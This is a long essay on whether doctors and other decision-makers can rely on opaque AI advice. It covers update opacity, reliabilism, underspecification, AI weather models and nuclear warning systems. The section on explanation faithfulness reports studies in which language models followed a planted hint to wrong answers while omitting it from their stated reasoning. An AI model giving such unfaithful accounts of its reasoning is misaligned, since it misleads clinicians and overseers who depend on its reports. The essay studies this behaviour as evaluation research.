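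The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes between not knowing how a neural network learns and not knowing what it has learned. In one sense, everyone in the field knows how networks learn. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, a 2024 paper on AI in mathematics, notes that students in a first course often program the standard training procedure themselves. The procedure measures the network's error on the training examples, calculates how each parameter contributed to that error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

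Someone can know the training procedure without understanding how a particular set of records led to a particular set of parameters. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "learning opacity" for this lack of understanding of what happens to the parameters during training. The process is very sensitive to detail. Hatherley (2025) notes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that presenting the same records in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

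Understanding how a network was trained is different from knowing which patterns drive its predictions. Suppose a sepsis model has learned that patients whose blood was tested at three in the morning are often seriously ill, because doctors order tests at that hour only when they are worried. An engineer could understand the training procedure perfectly without knowing about this pattern. Someone who knew nothing about training could discover it by changing the test time on a few records and watching the score. A doctor using the model needs to know about the pattern more than she needs to understand the training. If her hospital tests every patient at three in the morning, the pattern does not apply there, however the model learned it.

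### When the system changes

Hospitals and their patients change, so developers retrain their models on newer data. Hatherley argues that this creates a further problem, update opacity, in which even experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output for a case than an earlier version did. A doctor might see an estimate of 30% for a patient on Monday and, after an update, 10% for a patient with an identical record on Wednesday. She could see the same discrepancy between two hospitals that have each retrained the same product on local records. She cannot assume that the newer estimate is better, because additional training data sometimes makes a model less accurate, either overall or for the group it already served worst.

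Updates also invalidate what users have gradually learned about when to trust a system. Bansal and colleagues found that people and the system together performed much worse after an update until the users adjusted. A doctor may have learned from experience that only 10% of patients are ill when the adviser reports 30%. If an update corrects the fault and nobody tells her, she will keep discounting the number and wait when the risk really is 30%, at an expected loss of 1.2 units instead of 0.7.

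Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, the fraction of cases the old version of a system got right that the new version also gets right. If the old version was right about 80 of 100 patients and the new one is right about 90, including 72 of the original 80, the compatibility score is 90%. The new version is more accurate, but it is wrong about eight patients for whom the doctor had good reason to trust the old one.

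Human advisers also change their minds, but Hatherley argues that a colleague can usually say why her advice has changed, and that unexplained changes cause trouble among humans too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment kept changing without clear reasons, and doctors became confused and distrustful. Developers could at least issue a notice with each update, listing changes in accuracy and training data. Hatherley doubts that such general information would help a doctor interpret a changed score for one patient. The notice would still alert her that her old correction may be out of date.

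### The argument from opacity

Many writers on medical AI hold that doctors cannot use opaque advice properly. Mishra sets out their reasoning in order to reject it. It has three steps:

1. The decision-maker cannot see the reasons behind the advice.
2. She therefore cannot tell whether those reasons apply to the case in front of her.
3. She therefore cannot weigh the advice against her own view.

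A specialist may favour one treatment while an AI system recommends another. She cannot question a neural network, as she could a human colleague, to find the point on which they differ and perhaps change her mind. If she believes the system is about as competent as she is, she has no reason to prefer either opinion. Krishnan uses the term "reconciliation problem" for the difficulty of deciding how far to revise one's own judgement in such a case.

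The first two steps are broadly right about large neural networks, although a doctor can know something about a system's reasons without following its calculations. If the supplier publishes a list of the inputs, she can see that the system has no information about a patient's operation the day before. The step to the conclusion is weaker, because people can weigh advice by its source's record. Suppose the question is whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor is right for 80% of patients, the system is right for 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and the system will be right for 18 of those 26. A doctor who knows these figures should follow the system when they disagree, even if she knows nothing about its reasons.

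### Reliability without insight

Juan Durán has developed this reply into a theory called computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), he contrasts two ways of justifying belief in an algorithm's output. Supporters of transparency want to see how the algorithm produced the output. Reliabilists hold that the belief is justified if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that most of its outputs are true. A sepsis score of 30% is neither true nor false of a single patient, so reliability here has to mean something like agreement between the score and the proportion of such patients who turn out to be ill.

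Durán compares algorithms to microscopes. Someone looking through a microscope relies on the laws of optics used to build it, her own training, and a scientific community that can accept or reject what she reports. Similarly, the evidence for an algorithm's reliability includes its technical performance, the scientific knowledge and practice behind it, and its acceptance by competent communities.

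High accuracy is therefore not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. Its accuracy was about 95%, but fell to 48% when they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, which suggested that the original network had not simply memorised its examples. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, because facial features are no ground for such a belief. This seems right, but it makes the theory less independent of insight than it appears. The objection works only because everyone knows that the network used nothing except faces. If it had used several hundred unnamed variables, a critic would have had to find out what they were.

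Hatherley argues that reliabilism settles a disagreement between doctor and system only if one of them is demonstrably more reliable, and that which one is more reliable may depend on the patients compared. Suppose the system is right about 90% of all patients but only 70% of those with weakened immune systems, while the doctor is right about 80% of both groups.

| Doctor right | System right | Disagreements in which the system is right |
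|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% | 37% |

A comparison across all patients implies that the doctor should defer to the AI system, while a comparison across only immunosuppressed patients implies that she should keep to her own view. But an immunosuppressed patient also belongs to an age group, a hospital and a neighbourhood, and the comparison might come out differently for each. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one level of comparison to the others.

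His further claim that systems have seldom, if ever, been shown to be better than experts is quickly becoming outdated. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study by Brodeur and colleagues that compared a language model with several hundred physicians. The model matched or outperformed them at sorting emergency patients by urgency and at reasoning under uncertainty from written information. Results like this strengthen the case for following the system on average, but the problem of choosing the right comparison group remains. The doctor at the bedside can also see and examine the patient, while the model has only text.

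Reliabilists can also judge the doctor and the system as a single process, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) do in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. If the pair has made fewer errors in the past than either the doctor or the system alone, this is evidence that its conclusions deserve belief. This evidence helps a patient or a regulator decide whether to accept those conclusions, but it is less useful to the doctor. As Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can calculate such a comparison until the outcomes are known, so she cannot use it to decide whether to believe the system or herself about the patient in front of her.

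### When to defer to an opaque adviser

If a system is usually right, it is tempting to let its verdict replace one's own reasons entirely, since mixing in a less reliable judgement should make the result worse. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this. Even an excellent system may lack a fact that the user has, and a user impressed by its record may assume that it has already taken her fact into account. Lange would have people defer to a proven system by default, but hold back or reconsider in four situations:

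- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A list of a model's inputs can help a doctor decide whether to adjust its estimate, but it does not show how the model uses them. If the list shows that the model has no record of an operation the patient had yesterday, the doctor should adjust the estimate herself. If the operation is on the list, she still does not know whether the model gave it any weight. Adjusting for it might count the same fact twice, and not adjusting might leave it out altogether. To decide, she would need some insight into the model.

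An independent check can make it unnecessary to understand how a system reached its output. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may use opaque programs to reconstruct images of black holes, provided that other methods can check the results. In Wood and Rebera's example from security work, a system flags someone as a threat, but the operator sees on video that the person is unarmed, so she does not need to know what misled the system. Similarly, a doctor can often order another blood test. However, an analyst who receives a forecast of another government's intentions usually has no comparable check, and too few past forecasts to establish a track record. The argument from opacity is strongest in such cases.

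### Explanations and whether they are faithful

Developers often respond to opacity by adding an explanation to the output. One common program, LIME, approximates a complex model's behaviour around a single case with a much simpler model. If the complex model diagnoses flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue against it. For scans, a saliency map highlights the areas that most influenced the result. Both methods approximate the original model and can mislead. Hatherley cites work by Adebayo and colleagues in which such methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

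Language models write their own explanations, often as a series of reasoning steps. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. An explanation can be medically sound but unfaithful, for example if a model gives a textbook account of sepsis after basing its answer on something else.

Researchers usually cannot directly observe how a model reaches an answer, so they test whether its explanation is faithful by changing the input. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They deleted one of these concepts from the question, asked again and checked whether the answer changed. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer.

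One question described a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect whose mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts. Its answer changed when the researchers deleted the heart defect, but not when they deleted the facial abnormalities. Three of the five concepts passed the test, for a score of 0.60.

Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed. Model averages ranged from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (21.2% versus 39.8%). Scores were also lower on questions that a model answered consistently when asked ten times. Agreement between models was no better a sign, since pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited.

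Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often find correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them in plausible medical language, but the low scores may have another cause. Suppose a patient has a fever, low blood pressure and high lactate, and any two of these would be enough for a diagnosis of sepsis. A model that used and cited all three would score zero, because no single deletion would change its answer. Easy questions tend to contain such spare evidence, and models usually get them right. Conversely, a model that is unsure may change its answer whenever someone rewords or repeats the question, and every such change is scored as a sign of faithfulness. The gap in scores between correct and incorrect answers may therefore partly reflect how stable the models' answers were. Bolla and colleagues describe the score as a measure of the output's sensitivity and do not claim that it reveals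 the internal mechanism.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of three commercial models from 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model answered 100 examination questions in up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question on which each step relied. When the researchers blacked out one quotation at a time, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. Wrong answers were also more likely to become right than right answers were to become wrong, which the researchers consider likely evidence of unfaithfulness. But ChatGPT-5's correction rate is based on only eight questions that it first answered wrongly, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models. The visible gaps in the text may also have affected the answers.

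Another of their tests is more convincing because it adds a cause instead of removing one. The researchers appended a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. Redundant evidence cannot explain this result, because when the hint changed the answer and the explanation left it out, the explanation omitted what had made the difference. A hospital record can contain similar hints. If a colleague has written "probably viral" in the notes, a model might follow that remark and justify its answer with laboratory values.

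Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and researchers know much less about how faithful explanations are when a model works from a patient's full record. Jiang and colleagues reviewed ways of evaluating clinical reasoning and found that faithfulness was the least developed part of the field.

An explanation can describe a model perfectly faithfully even if the model misrepresents the disease. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) shows this with an extreme case in which two models give the right output for every input and both have faithful explanations, but only one has the structure of the thing it models. Even if a doctor learns from a faithful explanation that the model's 30% estimate rests on the patient's lactate, she still has to use her own knowledge to judge whether lactate is a good guide for this patient.

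### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An explanation could still be useful if it made bad advice easier to spot. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with written cases, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

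Most later experiments have had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the system's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

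Overall accuracy can hide opposite effects of explanations on how people respond to correct and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the two separately. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that explanations would improve decisions as long as the adviser was right more than about a third of the time. The improvement would come from people agreeing more often with an adviser that is usually right, and they would be no better at noticing when it is wrong.

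The trade-off was much steeper in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), in which physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 34% of the time if no citation seemed to support it and 77% of the time if one did. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the bad advice 92% of the time without apparent support and 35% of the time with it. On these figures, apparent support does more good than harm only if cases where the model alone is right are at least a third more common than cases where the physician alone is right. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have judged more generously,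 so the citations may have caused only part of the difference.

Expertise seems to offer some protection against incorrect AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation, including some written by language models. Explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. Across a wider body of research, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that the correctness of the advice and clinicians' prior views of AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

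These results are less surprising in light of the work on faithfulness. An explanation can expose a mistake only if explanations of wrong answers look different from explanations of right ones. A language model that has followed a misleading hint can produce the same orderly account of symptoms and test results as one that has not. Some researchers call the resulting danger the "white box paradox": a persuasive explanation of bad advice may leave the user worse off than no explanation, according to *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*

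### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of guessing how opaque ones work. Readable models include short decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. The model itself serves as the explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent how it works.

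A sepsis score might give two points each for low blood pressure and high lactate, and one each for fever and rapid breathing. A doctor whose patient has asthma can see that rapid breathing added a point, decide that it has another cause, and discount it. According to the argument from opacity, she could not do this with a neural network. When the score is updated, she can also compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

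The main objection to simple, readable models is that they may be less accurate. Rudin disputes this. Mishra accepts that this is contested but thinks some loss of accuracy is likely, especially with images. People design readable models around what they already understand about a disease. Mishra argues that for these models to keep matching the accuracy of neural networks, that understanding would have to grow as fast as the supply of data and computing power.

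A less accurate model can lead to better decisions if the doctor corrects more of its mistakes. Suppose an opaque model is wrong about 10 patients in 100 and a readable one is wrong about 13. The readable model is the better choice if it helps the doctor catch at least four more errors than she would with the opaque one, without rejecting any good advice. However, it may not help her do so. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whom Hatherley cites, found that too much information about a model can make its users overconfident.

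Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside large networks so that people don't have to choose between accuracy and readability. They have had some success with image models, in which the early layers typically respond to fine detail and later ones to shapes and whole objects. Secrecy can still prevent this kind of study. Afolabi and colleagues had no access to the internals of the three commercial models, so they could only vary the questions and compare the answers. Wood and Rebera see no reliable way for users or developers, even with full access, to trace how a large network gets from a particular input to its output. A hospital that wants a sepsis score based on a few dozen measurements can reasonably ask for a model its doctors can read. For a brain scan or a written diagnosis, it will usually have to rely on an opaque system's track record and on independent checks.

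## Predictions without a theory behind them

When an AI system advises a doctor, its track record covers past patients whose outcomes are known. To apply that record to a new patient, the doctor needs a reason to expect the earlier pattern to continue. A theory could provide one, but researchers have no adequate theory of why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produces models that do well on new cases. There may also be no adequate theory of what the system is predicting, such as another government's next move.

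A model can lack a theory even if anyone can read it. Polygenic risk scores, which add up small contributions from many genetic variants, are an example. People usually inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant that causes a condition and a harmless neighbour predict it about equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of such neighbours. The scores were about equally accurate for the mostly British population used to build them. For other people their accuracy varied far more, and a score's accuracy in the first group was only weakly correlated with its accuracy in the second (rank correlation 0.135). A doctor could read every weight in the formula without learning which variants affect the eye.

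A calculation that nobody can follow may still have a theory behind it. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that many of the best scientific theories yield predictions only after a computer has performed millions of operations. No expert could reproduce these operations by hand, but a few equations determine all of them, so scientists know what the result depends on.

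| | Theory of what it predicts | No such theory |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow the calculation | An epidemic model with three equations | A genetic risk score |
| People cannot follow the calculation | A physics-based weather simulation | A neural network that forecasts an enemy's plans |

### Why deep learning works on new cases

Classical learning theory explains why simple models work on cases outside their training data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) gives the usual form of its guarantees:

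error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + *C*/*P*

*P* is the number of training cases and *C* is the model's capacity, a measure of how many different patterns it could fit. A simple model with plenty of data has a small *C*/*P*, so if it does well on the training cases, it must do nearly as well on new ones.

The guarantee is useless for large neural networks. Suppose researchers label each training patient "sepsis" or "no sepsis" by tossing a coin. A large network can learn these labels with zero training error, but it will mislabel half of new patients because nothing predicts a coin toss. For the inequality to hold, *C*/*P* must therefore be at least 50%. Neither *C* nor *P* changes when the same network learns from the true labels, so the theory still can't guarantee an error below 50%, even though the network may mislabel only 5% of new patients.

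In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that no unified framework explains why or how networks learn so well, and that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error. But they argue that a theory is emerging. For example, researchers can solve the mathematics of some simplified networks exactly, and simple empirical laws describe how performance changes with scale. They add that nothing about the training process is hidden, since a researcher can record every parameter at every step. They attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the process, which is a further reason to treat missing theory separately from secrecy.

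It is unclear how much a finished theory of this kind would help a doctor. Simon and colleagues expect it to describe average behaviour and broad statistics, but she wants to know about one patient. Classical guarantees also cover only new cases from the same source as the training data, so she could not use even a perfect guarantee to judge whether a 30% estimate holds at another hospital. A clear statement of where the theory stops applying would be more useful, and Simon and colleagues include this among their aims.

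### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but differ in other ways. Developers then can't use the test data to choose among these models, and which one a hospital gets is arbitrary.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for *D* days. Early in the outbreak, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*. Case counts from the first weeks can be used to estimate this rate, but not β and *D* separately. In the invented figures below, infections double about every 2.3 days in all three epidemics.

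| New infections per infected person per day (β) | Days infectious (*D*) | Early growth rate | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 40% |

A program that fits the early data perfectly could predict any of these peaks, depending on the value of *D* from which it starts its search. The theory doesn't prevent this, but it still helps, because *D* represents how long patients stay infectious, which epidemiologists can measure to rule out most of the candidates. The parameters of a neural network usually have no such meaning, so nobody can measure them independently.

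The same team then tested working medical systems. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The versions performed similarly on photographs from familiar types of camera. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type absent from the training data. Two versions gave about equally accurate probabilities for the familiar types, but the accuracy of their probabilities differed markedly for the new one. The researchers had only 287 test images from the new type, but they calculated that chance alone was unlikely to explain the wider variation.

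Another experiment used records from 703,782 patients to build and test fifteen versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The versions scored within about two points of one another on the ordinary test. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, scores fell and spread out, which showed that the versions had relied to different degrees on when and how doctors order tests. After these changes, two versions that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, mostly changed their decisions about different patients or at different times. A version trained without time information did just as well on the ordinary test, so this reliance was unnecessary.

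Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour the wrong pattern. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer program that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so every well-trained version would tend to use them. Retraining the program with new random seeds can expose underspecification but would not expose this fault.

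### What later experiments found

The 2020 experiments mostly looked for problems in unfamiliar cases. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found them in familiar cases too. Their main experiment used five kinds of medical image and four network designs, with 50 models for each combination that differed only in some of their random starting values. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group. Yet a patient's diagnosis could still depend on those starting values. The 50 models did not all agree on 1.2% of images in the best combination, which used blood cells, and on 50% in the worst, which used breast ultrasound.

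The 50% figure can suggest more disagreement than there was, because it counts an image even if 49 models agree and only one differs. The models may also have been less equally accurate than the tests implied. In one breast ultrasound group, accuracy varied by as much as 16%, and a larger test set might have shown that some of those models really were worse.

More accurate models reduce the problem. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network on a set of eye scans, average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed. But every model got some images wrong in the same way, so their agreement was misleading for those patients.

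Language models show a similar pattern. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared small models that differed only in their seeds. The models' predictions diverged sharply in one phase of training, even though all of them were improving. Later, the larger models grew more alike again, especially in predicting common words. For rare words, the models could end up less alike than before training. The largest had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so today's models may agree more. If the pattern persists, models are likely to disagree when predicting the names of rare diseases and drugs.

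*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, and warns that a model may do well on unfamiliar data by accident. A hospital that tests one version of a model at a new site therefore can't assume the next version will behave the same way. Underspecification also makes products harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows by simulation that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to call one medical imaging model better than another.

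### Assumptions that nobody can list

Scorzato argues more generally that this sensitivity to detail makes estimates of a deep network's reliability hard to judge. Infinitely many models fit any set of data and disagree about the next case, so every estimate of a model's reliability depends on assumptions as well as data. To judge the estimate, people have to know those assumptions. Traditional scientific models make relatively few, and the same ones apply to a wide range of phenomena. A deep network's output may depend on its design, its starting values and small details of its training. Nobody knows which of these matter, so Scorzato counts them all as assumptions. The list is too long for anyone to grasp, so people cannot say exactly what they want to estimate the reliability of.

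The claim about length is the easiest to dispute. Scorzato measures a model's complexity by the shortest available statement of its assumptions. A network may have a billion starting values, but a short program generates them all from a single seed, so the program and seed together state them fairly briefly. The network is still open to criticism, because a short statement doesn't help someone who doesn't know which parts of it can change without changing the result. The argument is better if it rests on sensitivity to detail rather than length.

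A network's sensitivity varies from task to task, and developers can partly measure it by retraining with other seeds. In the blood cell study, starting values affected about one image in a hundred, so a hospital could reasonably ignore them for that task. Scorzato accepts that if a few simple rules made the outcome stable, only those rules would count as assumptions. However, retraining measures sensitivity only to the details that developers thought to vary, and only on the cases they have. Without photographs from the new camera, the networks for eye disease would have looked stable.

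Scorzato also denies that success on test data can replace knowledge of the assumptions. Such success is informative only if future cases resemble past ones, and he argues that this condition is no use without further assumptions about what the cases are like. His claim is too strong, because a random sample can be enough to estimate the error rate. Suppose a hospital tests the system on 1,000 patients drawn at random from those it treats and finds that it is wrong about 100 of them. The error rate among all its patients is then very probably between 8% and 12%, whatever the patients are like and however the system works. The hospital has assumed only that the draw was random. Scorzato's argument does hold when the system moves to another hospital or the patients change, because the sample was not drawn from those patients.

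He limits the argument further by conceding that complexity is no reason to reject a network when no simpler model covers the same cases, and that nobody needs to estimate a network's reliability if an independent test will check each answer.

### Physical laws and human conduct

The other gap depends on what is being predicted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, advises commanders to distinguish predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which it says there are no accurate models and no directly observed data. A single system may make both kinds. After an enemy launches a missile, for instance, the system might calculate where it will land and estimate whether the enemy will fire another. Gravity and air resistance largely determine where the missile lands, but whether the enemy fires again depends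 on the intentions of a few people, who may not have decided yet. CSET says some uncertainty about an enemy's actions will always remain.

The distinction is useful but too sharp. Some human behaviour is regular enough to predict without a theory. For example, a hospital can predict how many people will come to its emergency department on a winter Monday because there have been many similar Mondays and no single person's choice affects the total much. A sepsis score falls between physics and conduct. It depends partly on how bodies respond to infection, which is much the same everywhere, and partly on when doctors order tests, which is a local habit. The kidney experiment showed that models with the same test score can rely on these two factors to different degrees.

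### The missing cyclones

Weather forecasting shows how much a theory of the subject can help, even when the AI system does not use it. Traditional models make forecasts by solving the equations of the atmosphere. Most AI models instead learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They have outperformed the best traditional models at forecasts of up to ten days, including the paths of tropical cyclones.

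*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI weather model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. The researchers trained versions of the model FourCastNet on three datasets drawn from global weather data for 1979 to 2015. The first was the full record. The second left out every sample containing a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, about a quarter of the data. The third, a control, left out the same amount of data but kept the strong storms. They trained five models on each dataset from different random starting values, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest class.

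The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. In these data, Category 5 begins below 970 hectopascals (hPa). The control group and the models trained on the full record forecast the storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The models trained without strong tropical cyclones seldom predicted a pressure much below 980 hPa. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm that was already strong, these models predicted it would weaken.

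One of the test storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. The researchers ran each of the five deprived models from 51 slightly different starting conditions, and all 255 forecasts began with the storm weakening. The predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Anyone relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. Like the networks in Young's two-region problem, the models agreed because they had all failed to learn the same thing.

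Ordinary tests would not have revealed the fault. The deprived models did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strongest ones. Very strong storms are so rare that failing on all of them barely affects an average score.

In two further versions, the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models forecast Category 5 storms in that region much better than the models trained without any strong tropical cyclones. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full record. The models trained without any strong tropical cyclones still had plenty of storms from outside the tropics with equally low pressure in their training data, but these helped much less. Such storms draw their energy from a different process. Meteorologists can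 explain the difference because they have a theory of cyclones, without which they might have expected any low-pressure storm to be a good substitute.

Building the laws of physics into the model might not have helped. In a real cyclone, wind and pressure balance each other in a known way. Near the centre of the storm, even the models trained on the full record failed to reproduce this balance, and they came no closer to it than those trained on only part of it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the predictions failed mainly because the training data lacked similar examples. They think it is more promising to add strong storms generated by physics-based simulations to the training data.

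The experiment covered one older model and one type of event, and newer systems are better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading physics-based forecast, by a larger margin near cyclones than across the globe. Because the researchers tested finished models and did not withhold strong storms from training, the results show progress on cyclones but do not show whether a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

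An analyst forecasting an adversary's move has much less theory to rely on. No equations connect a government's situation with its decision, so no simulator can supply realistic examples of crises that never happened. The analyst also has no theory for identifying which past crises resemble the present one in the ways that matter, as there was for cyclones in different oceans. Unlike a hurricane, an adversary who learns of the forecast may change plans because of it.

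### A nuclear crisis

Advice in a nuclear crisis combines these difficulties. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports a debate in January 2025 about whether AI should help American leaders interpret warnings of a nuclear attack. Both speakers assumed that a human would decide whether to launch. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that AI should help, because an intercontinental missile arrives within half an hour and a system that quickly recognised a launch and worked out the flight path would give the president more time to think. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied that there is no training data for nuclear war. He expected AI to fail in a situation unlike anything in its training, and feared that good performance in peacetime would lead people to trust it anyway.

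Mineiro and Scharre were partly talking about different tasks. Mineiro's case is strongest for flight paths, because they follow physical laws and test launches provide real examples. Scharre's objection applies mainly to judgements about an adversary's intentions. His claim that AI cannot adapt to new conditions is too broad, since FourCastNet had some success forecasting strong storms in an ocean for which its training data contained none. But nobody could know before a nuclear crisis whether a system would adapt to it.

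To illustrate Scharre's worry about peacetime performance, suppose a warning system reports "no attack" every day for ten years and is right each time. A broken system that reported "no attack" whatever the sensors detected would have given the same 3,600-plus correct answers. The record shows that the system does not raise false alarms in normal times, but not what it would do in an attack.

Scoring the advice after a crisis would hardly be easier. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of an enemy launch at 30%, the president makes a concession, and no launch follows. That outcome had a probability of 70% if the true risk was 30%, and 99% if it was 1%, so it favours the lower figure by only about 1.4 to 1. The concession may also have prevented a launch, in which case the outcome is even weaker evidence of the original risk. Ten similar crises would provide much better evidence, but each would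 carry the risk of a launch.

Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that exercises and wargames are essential but cannot fully substitute for real crises, because no current model or simulation captures the whole system of nuclear command in a real crisis. He adds that even if AI were kept out of that system, leaders could still rely on an untested model without knowing it. Intelligence staff may use a language model for routine analysis, and its output may reach a briefing for the president. He therefore wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

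Human advisers have no experience of nuclear war either, and nobody can show that their estimates are accurate. Advisers can at least state the assumptions behind an estimate, so a president can ask why an adviser thinks the adversary is bluffing and judge whether the reason fits what is known. A language model can also offer reasons, but those reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

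### Treatments without a known mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London objects to the demand for a theory. He argues that medicine often uses treatments whose mechanism is unknown, and that careful testing is enough to justify them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. By the same reasoning, trials should be able to justify using an AI adviser without an explanation of how it works.

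Theory also protects less against error than its defenders sometimes suggest. Scorzato himself notes that physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before discovering that they do not always hold. In the epidemic example, the forecaster had the right equations and could still badly mispredict the peak. A doctor should usually prefer good results from a thousand patients like hers to an elegant theory.

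London's argument works well for a sepsis adviser at a large hospital. Cases are frequent, outcomes arrive within days, and next month's patients will mostly resemble last month's. The hospital can check how many patients given a 30% risk have sepsis, and correct the figure if it is wrong. It can do this without a theory of deep learning or a complete theory of sepsis.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when an AI adviser moves to a new setting. Nobody knew how aspirin worked, but its mechanism lay in the human body, and bodies are much alike from one hospital to the next. A sepsis model may rely partly on the hours at which nurses take blood, which can differ between hospitals in the same town. Developers may also retrain a model every few months, whereas a drug remains the same molecule. Doctors can often rely on a drug trial from another country, but consistent testing of a model would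 have to cover each new setting and version.

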